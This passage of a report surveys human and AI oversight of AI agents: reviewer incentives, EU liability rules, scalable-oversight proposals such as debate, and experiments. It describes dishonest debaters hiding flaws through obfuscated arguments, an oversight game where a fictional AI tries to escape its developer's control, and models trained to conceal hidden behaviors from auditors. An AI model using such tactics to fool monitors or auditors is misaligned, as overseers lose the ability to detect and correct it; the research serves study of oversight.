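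On the other hand, reviewers learn more from each fault they find in a copy. Under the Irish standard, auditors who notice that several faults share a feature, such as the type of transaction, may extend their checks to every item with that feature. The standard also warns that such faults may be intentional and indicate fraud. Similarly, a company that finds one serious fault can search all the work its agents did in similar situations, and one correction to the model may fix every copy. But if the fault suggests that the model is misaligned, the company may have to stop its whole AI workforce until it understands the cause, whereas an employer who catches one dishonest employee rarely has to stop everyone else from working.

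### When people stop checking

Even when a check is worthwhile for an organization, the person responsible for it may prefer to skip it. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task alone, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the cost of the effort. In a simplified form of their model, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if

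$$(1-a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,w - c\big]\,r > v$$

Here $a$ and $w$ are the success rates of the AI and the worker, $b$ is the gain from success, $\ell$ is the loss from failure, and $c$ is the cost of redoing the task. At the start of a check, $r$ is how quickly it finds errors and $v$ is its cost per unit of effort. As the AI improves, its failure rate $1-a$ shrinks, so there is less reason to check.

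In the paper's example, $b$ is 8, $\ell$ is 6, $w$ is 75% and $v$ is 1. For a worker with $c = 2.5$ and $r = 0.8$, the model gives these results:

| AI success rate | Share of AI errors the worker catches | Success rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33% | 74% |
| 75% | 21% | 79% |
| 80% | 12% | 82% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% |

Checking declines as the AI improves and stops once the AI's success rate reaches about 84%. That isn't necessarily bad, because an AI with a 90% success rate and no checks does better than one with a 65% success rate whose work is checked. But if the amount of work grew more than 2.6-fold while the AI improved from 65% to 90%, the number of failures would still rise.

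The change is more sudden when a worker switches from doing the task to delegating it. When the AI succeeds 67% of the time, a worker who is fast ($c = 1$) but poor at finding AI errors ($r = 0.2$) does the task alone and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI's success rate reaches 69%, this worker delegates everything and checks nothing, so the success rate falls to 69% even though the AI has improved. Under the employer's valuation in the model, delegation by this worker isn't worthwhile until the AI succeeds about 74% of the time.

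Huang and colleagues emphasize that small differences in checking skill can cause equally sharp changes, so two similar workers may treat the same AI very differently. They chose their numbers to make these thresholds visible. Their model assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is. If workers overestimate its reliability, they check even less.

Paying people for accurate results doesn't solve this problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend Bastani and Cachon's result on the rising cost of attentive reviewers. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right and so earns almost as much as a careful one.

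Their remedy is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. For example, suppose effort $e$ catches a share $e$ of errors and costs the reviewer $e^2/2$, and the employer wants reviewers to catch half of the errors. If 2% of tasks contain planted errors, a bonus of 25 is enough.

| AI error rate | Average pay per task if it depends on accuracy | Average pay per task with planted errors |
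|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | About 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | About 500 | 0.25 |

The planted errors have to look like the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognize them. The company can imitate common mistakes, especially if it has kept a record of past ones. Misaligned behavior is harder to imitate, because nobody knows what a well-hidden case would look like. Planting errors keeps reviewers attentive but doesn't reduce the number of tasks they have to review.

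Reviewers need to stay skilled as well as attentive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases, $h$, that people must work through themselves to keep the ability to take over from AI:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how fast people learn from its failures, and $\gamma$ is how fast unused skill fades. If $\varphi$ is ten times $\gamma$, the required share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten, which would mean AI could save little human time. But the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If checking a correct answer teaches them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 91% falls to about 17%. The paper allows for such learning and notes that the required share still rises as AI improves.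 But the size of the share matters more for the cost of oversight, and it depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct answers.

### Liability and legal duties

Liability can restore checking by raising the loss from failure. In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker with $c = 2.5$ doesn't check an AI that succeeds 90% of the time. The worker would check if the loss from failure rose from 6 to more than 12. At a success rate of 99%, the loss would have to exceed 162. An employer can also reward checking directly if it can observe real effort and not just clicks on an approval button. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would keep this worker checking until the AI's success rate reached 87.5%, instead of 84%.

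A company makes a similar calculation. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a fault that does $20,000 of damage, and a reviewer catches 80% of faults. Each check then prevents $16 of damage on average. If a check costs $10, a company that bears all the damage will pay for it, but one that bears only half will not. If the fault rate falls to 1 in 10,000, a check prevents only $1.60 of damage on average, and even a fully liable company can reasonably skip it. That reasoning fails when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, because the company can't lose more than that.

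European law will soon make sellers liable for some of this damage. The new Product Liability Directive covers harm to people from defective products, and it counts software as a product, according to a European Parliament summary. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) sets the start date, so that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for their financial losses. This excludes many of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make, such as a bad investment. ActuIA notes that customers of the bank JPMorgan bear the losses its agent causes.

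In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have gone further, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

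The AI Act's main rule on oversight, Article 14, does not apply yet. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which are still unfinished.

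The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's answers. Article 26, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organizations must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

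Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per person, and Article 26 leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator might still conclude that one person who approves thousands of decisions a day isn't overseeing them effectively, but companies can't yet know how many would be too many. Article 14 ties human effort to volume only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so acting on 1,000 matches requires at least 2,000 confirmations. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law.

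## Scalable oversight proposals and the human effort they need in theory

A reviewer with unlimited time still can't check work they don't understand. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after AI systems reach and pass human ability. Most proposals use AI systems to break a hard judgment into pieces that a person can handle.

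Oversight can be scalable in two senses. It scales with capability if people can still tell good work from bad as the work gets harder. It scales with quantity if the human effort per piece of work falls as fast as the number of pieces rises. If an expert could tell in an hour whether any research paper was sound, however advanced, oversight of papers would scale perfectly with capability, but checking a million papers would still take a million hours. Random sampling works for any number of invoices, but only if the reviewer can tell whether an invoice is correct.

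Most of the proposals address capability. Whether they also help with quantity depends on whether people make judgments only during training or every time someone uses the system.

### Splitting a hard question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better, and splits it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risk. The current AI model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The cycle repeats with harder questions, because the improved model can handle harder subquestions.

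A person splits only one question at a time, because the model has already learned to answer the parts. No one has to work through the whole tree of questions, which would contain 111,111 questions if each split into ten and the splitting went five levels deep. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it then generates most of the training examples.

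Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Learning to split the problems took between 6,000 and 24,000 requests to the expert, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, the "expert" was a hand-written program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split realistic tasks this way. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more requests.

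The method also requires that a person with several copies of the model outperform one copy alone. Errors could prevent this. If an answer depends on five subanswers that are each right 99% of the time, it is right about 95% of the time. If the model learns to answer with that accuracy and the next level again depends on five subanswers, accuracy falls to about 77%. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an added safeguard, in which the person and the model together also inspect the model during training.

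*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI helpers assist the evaluation instead of answering parts of the question. In ordinary reward modeling, people rate an AI system's output, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the system to get high predicted ratings. When the output is too complex for people to rate unaided, they use helpers that developers trained the same way on easier tasks. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a helper for traffic planning. People train the first helpers without assistance, and each later level relies on feedback from the level below.

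Human effort here grows with difficulty, because harder work needs more helpers. Suppose an evaluation needs five helpers and each of those needs five of its own. Developers then have to train 31 systems, including the main one. If each system takes 10,000 human ratings, the total is 310,000, no matter how much work the finished system does. But a flaw in an early helper can affect every evaluation above it, so people also need a way to detect deceptive behavior in the helpers.

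### A debate over a million steps

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. The central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

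A long calculation illustrates why this could save human effort. Suppose an AI agent, the defender, has processed a million payments and refunds and reports the closing balance. A second AI system, the challenger, disputes it. In each round, the defender states the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If the challenger accepts that balance, the error must come later; otherwise, it must come earlier.

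| Round | Balance stated after transaction | Does the challenger accept it? | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,501 to 750,000 |

After 10 rounds fewer than 1,000 transactions remain in dispute, and after 20 rounds only transaction 700,000 does. Both systems agree that the balance before it was $48,200, and the record shows a $300 refund to a customer. The defender says the refund raised the balance to $48,500, and the challenger says it lowered the balance to $47,900. The judge reads that one record, subtracts $300 and rules for the challenger. A billion transactions would take about 30 rounds and still require only one judgment.

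Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge alone can verify only answers that have a reasonably short proof, but the same judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation it is, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a circuit of size $s$, that takes at most

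$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million operations and 33 for a billion. This measures reading and not thinking. If the disputed step is whether a clinical trial was well designed, the judge may need hours to decide it.

The guarantees depend on the judge evaluating the final step reliably. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever fits their prior views, or lose track of a long debate even when they could check each step separately. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage for two simple ways of helping people evaluate an AI system's answers, though neither was a full debate.

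Training also has to produce good debaters, and it could get stuck in a cycle. Both systems learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so when one starts lying again, it wins.

### When the honest debater has limited computing power

The 2018 theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a realistic limit on the honest debater's. In the paper's simplest protocol, the defender writes out every step of its reasoning and the challenger points to a single mistake. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each system, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

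For a task of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to $T \log T$, only a little more than the task itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows. A developer could therefore train a model to draft long contracts by showing people a fixed number of sentences from each one.

A constant number of human ratings can still be very large, because people don't always give the same answer. Suppose an AI system, the defender, reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one for a methodological flaw. It has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study, and the defender loses if the share who agree is too far from 75%. The number of ratings grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to people's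 judgments. If those judgments shift by one percentage point, the probability of a given conclusion shifts by at most $K$ points. The constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings to settle one objection when $K$ is 1, and about 2 billion when $K$ is 10. A less demanding standard of accuracy would need far fewer, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a practical number.

It also requires that the defender be able to write an argument so complete that people could in principle check all of it, and that both debaters predict human judgments accurately. Many tasks may fail the first requirement, including those for which AI systems reach good answers in ways that nobody can explain.

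### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Debates that break claims into smaller ones as they proceed, without a full written argument, face the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest system can break an easy question into claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one.

Suppose two systems debate whether a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest defender claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems can establish that one of these claims is false, but neither can identify which. A challenger that guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the right range. After six rounds of splitting, its chance of having chosen correctly every time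 is one in a million, so the dishonest defender nearly always wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a person judges the last claim. The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

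If one of ten parts is false and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After a second round of the same process, it is off by about 1 point. The prover earns very little because hiding the flaw from the estimator also hides it from the prover.

Under the theorem, an honest prover that knows the answers can earn at least a minimum reward against any estimator. If the prover often lies, an honest estimator can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. That effort can still be large, because the bound on it includes the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each split. The factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

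The guarantee for honest provers also requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when its parts become slightly less certain. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability. If the only way to split a correct argument is unstable, the prover loses even though it is right. The protocol therefore solves the problem for safety but is less useful, because it blocks obfuscated arguments by also rejecting some sound ones, such as long proofs in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker and using debate for the rest.

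Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. In their example, a defender claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion. If the defender says that 66 do, but in fact most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misrepresented, and a challenger that picks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the defender says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The challenger can then object that the argument is too fragile, and the defender loses.

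If each round gives the challenger at least a $1/\rho$ chance of following the error, the challenger catches a false claim after $d$ rounds with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. The debaters have to repeat the debate many times to be confident of catching it. In the table, $\rho$ is 4 and each claim is split into 99 parts.

| Rounds | Lowest chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance of catching it | Final claims in the whole argument |
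|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,100 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1 in about a million | About 3.1 million | About 90 billion billion |

With these numbers, an argument 1,000 times as large needs about eight times as many debates. That is much less work than checking everything, but each debate ends with a human judgment, so the human effort for each claim still grows with difficulty. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for answers. That limit counts the challenger's and the judge's questions together. A challenger that predicts human answers well could search for the flaw itself and show a person only the claim it thinks is false. Oversight would then mostly need compute, which can grow with AI work, but people would be relying on the challenger's predictions.

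### Learning from weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require people to judge the hard cases. Developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope it learns the intended task, including on questions the supervisor would get wrong. In research, the weak supervisor is usually a smaller AI model. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding et al., 2024) trains several weak models on examples labeled by people and combines their output to supervise a stronger model on harder material.

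People label a limited set of work that they understand. The number of labels need not grow with the difficulty or quantity of the work, so this proposal would require the least human effort if it were reliable. Its reliability depends on what the strong model learns from the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, a strong model may treat them as noise and do better than its supervisor. If the supervisor always accepts false claims that sound confident, the model may learn to sound confident rather than to be correct. People would have trouble noticing this on hard questions, where they can't tell which answers are right.

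### When the amount of work grows

Most of these methods train a model, and developers can stop using them once training ends. Irving and colleagues note that a system trained through debate can give its answer without debating. In doubly-efficient debate, the two systems still debate when someone uses them, but people accept the result unless the challenger objects. As with an audit, people then spend effort on each model rather than on each piece of work. This saves effort only if the model behaves in use as it did in training.

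A company that wants a human to judge a debate about every result loses that advantage. With a million results a day and one minute per judgment, it would need about 2,100 judges working eight-hour days. If the challenger disputes only 1% of results, the company needs 21 judges, but tripling the number of results would still triple the number of judges. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people judge only some of the debates. Oversight can then keep up with the number of results, provided the predictor doesn't make the same mistakes as the debaters.

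*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee for agents already in use. Before each step, the agent scores several possible actions by how useful it expects them to be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or passing the task to a person. Weaker AI overseers also score each action, and the system reduces the agent's score by a penalty that grows with the gap between the overseers' scores for that action and for the fallback. It then takes the action with the highest remaining score.

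The weight on the penalty, $\lambda$, changes after every action:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the violation rate the company will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels out 19 safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate at or below one in 20. After $n$ actions, the observed rate is at most

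$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the fallback. If $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\bar{\lambda}$ is 1, the bound is 16% after 100 actions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

The overseers don't need to understand everything the agent does, but they must score harmful actions differently from the fallback. If they barely notice the difference, the weight has to rise much further before it prevents violations. The agent may then choose the fallback even when a useful action would have been harmless, so poor oversight slows the work down instead of letting it through unchecked.

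The guarantee still requires checking finished work, because someone has to find out after each action whether it was a violation. The method tolerates delays and random errors in this feedback, but not systematic errors. If the checker misses half of all violations, the method holds the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate may be 10%. A company might check only a random tenth of actions and count each violation it finds ten times. This gives the right rate on average, so the result for noisy feedback should still apply, though the rate would take longer to settle.

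Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It controls the rate of violations, not their number or severity, so with a 5% target, a million actions could include 50,000 violations.

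## Experiments on weaker overseers and stronger systems

In theory, a weak judge can supervise a strong system if the oversight protocol reduces a hard question to one the judge can answer. Researchers test this by pairing overseers with more capable AI systems on tasks to which the researchers know the answers. These experiments can measure how much more capable a system can be than its overseer before oversight fails, but most involve far less work than a company's agents produce.

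### Four games between an overseer and an opponent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly their enemy. In debate, the overseer is the judge and the debaters are its opponents. In the code game, a reviewer looks for a hidden malfunction in a program. In the war game, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer's control, and a third model decides the outcome.

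They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. An overseer wins half its games against an opponent with the same rating, and one in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. They compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

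They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern. In the oversight games, the two sides often improved at different speeds. The table's last column gives the estimated success rate when the opponent's general ability is 400 points higher and the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps, as explained below.

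| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| War game | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their much lower rates aren't directly comparable. Recchia and colleagues also question the finding that better judges win more debates while better debaters don't. The questions didn't get harder, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

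In the code game, more capable opponents produced working hidden malfunctions more often, but these were no harder for reviewers to detect. The opponents' rising scores are therefore weak evidence that they were getting better at deception.

The 14 models are also old. Most of the tests took place between February and April 2025, with models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3. The strongest of the 14 was only 274 points above the weakest, so the rates at 400 points come from extending the fitted lines beyond any gap Engels and colleagues tested.

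### Nested oversight

Nested oversight divides a wide capability gap between overseer and system into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If this worked, people would be needed only at the start of the chain, and compute could supply the rest of the oversight.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. With a total gap of $g$ points and $n$ equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

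$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(g/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Here $a$ is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Smaller steps are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail, much as intent can get lost between levels of a hierarchy.

If the gap is 400 points and the overseer's advantage is also 400, the two cancel out in a single step and the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

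| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the overseer has no advantage, since extra steps then make things worse. Even with a very large advantage, the best number is only about one step for every 174 points of the gap. Nesting can therefore improve only the kinds of oversight that already favor the overseer. Finding tasks and rules that give overseers a large advantage matters more than adding steps.

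Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each chain has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that none has failed drops below half after 14 generations.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps. Their formula treats the steps as independent, although related models may share blind spots. The opponents were also playing a role assigned by a prompt. An AI system with its own reasons to evade oversight might behave differently, especially if it could prepare over a long period.

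### People with an AI assistant

Early experiments with human overseers used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI model knows more than the participants but less than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and researchers compare these with the experts' answers. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants chatted with a model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialized exams or about a long story they had five minutes to read.

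| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result for the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone, which was encouraging. But each result for people, with or without the model, comes from only four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for doing better unaided than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers do not. The 52-billion-parameter model is now very old.

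Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

To limit this effect, Recchia and colleagues used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model that got three of the four right when asked directly. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

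In the second study, 106 freelancers each checked 48 AI answers, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. Those who received AI suggestions about what to look up got 73% right, and those who didn't got 74%. Accepting every AI answer without checking would have scored 75%. The checks cost $17.50 each before bonuses, or about $89,000 in total.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence for an answer they had already seen. Ten other people worked without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that reviewers should form their own view first, but the idea is worth testing with a larger group.

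The models in these studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old too. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to lead to useful research. Newer models may do better, but their mistakes may also be harder to find.

### Debates with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from debate. The experiments involved 507 non-experts on topics that included little-known technologies. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Accuracy was 51.3% before the advice and 48.8% after.

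Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so judging a debate took little time. But people who read a debate still got more than 40% of the two-choice questions wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, though each extra vote requires another person's time. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

In a combined sample, people's judgments were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold, so a company that relied only on these judgments would need another way to check the remaining 72%.

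AI judges matter more for overseeing large volumes of work, because a company can run more copies of them, but debate helped them less reliably. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve their decisions.

AI judges can still be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% of COVID-19 claims right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But when a judge already knows many of the answers, its accuracy is weak evidence of how much the debate helped, and the judge is a poor stand-in for a weaker overseer.

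### Speed, volume and fatigue

Most of these trials measure accuracy, but oversight capacity also depends on speed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured both. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, and reviewers have to check whether the claim meets the legal requirements. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%.

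That saving would let each reviewer handle 32% to 52% more cases. The assistant is clearly useful, but if the work to be reviewed tripled every year, as in the earlier example, reviewers would need another improvement of this size every three to five months to keep up.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Reviewers have to spend time checking each invented problem. Larger models were better critics, but they also produced work that was harder to criticize, so better critics may not reduce the number of missed flaws.

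Overseers can also become faster and more confident without judging better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects.

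This seems to conflict with Carro and colleagues' finding that confident judgments are more reliable. The results may differ because people judging a debate see the case against an answer, whereas people reviewing an agent's finished work don't. If so, a company shouldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second check unless it has tested whether their confidence predicts accuracy on that kind of work.

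We know much less about fatigue. Each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged a single debate. Bowman and colleagues' participants improved by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of their 100 questions, but there were only eight participants, and they saw the correct answers as they went. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked over several weeks and mostly researched one answer at a time. None of these tasks is much like a job in which a person watches many agents all day and rarely finds anything wrong.

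*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, including the code automated researchers write and the experiments they run.

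### AI agents that audit models

Auditing a model could be an efficient use of AI overseers, because one audit can cover every copy. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents find a hidden problem in a model. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit these behaviors.

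An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With an ordinary chat interface, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best additional tool, which had another model write many different prompts, raised this to 58.0%. For the group of models that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across all sets of tools was 22.2%, and no additional tool improved on the chat interface by more than about two percentage points.

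Because the audits are automatic, a developer could run more of them, but repetition helps much more with some behaviors than with others. Using only chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. On one type of model, it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, another 16 audits would have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct guess, but that guess could be one of as many as 160. Sheshadri and colleagues found that testing a guess is easier than coming up with the right one, so AI systems might be able to do much of the testing too.

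Using different kinds of audits may help more than repeating one kind. When the agent could read summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17.

In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model. Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so AI auditors have an advantage in testing and comparing methods.

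Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment doesn't test a weaker overseer. Both models are also now old. Researchers planted the behaviors, which may make them easier to find than problems that develop during ordinary training. A developer therefore can't use the 58% success rate to estimate how many problems an audit of its newest model would miss.

### AI agents that do oversight research

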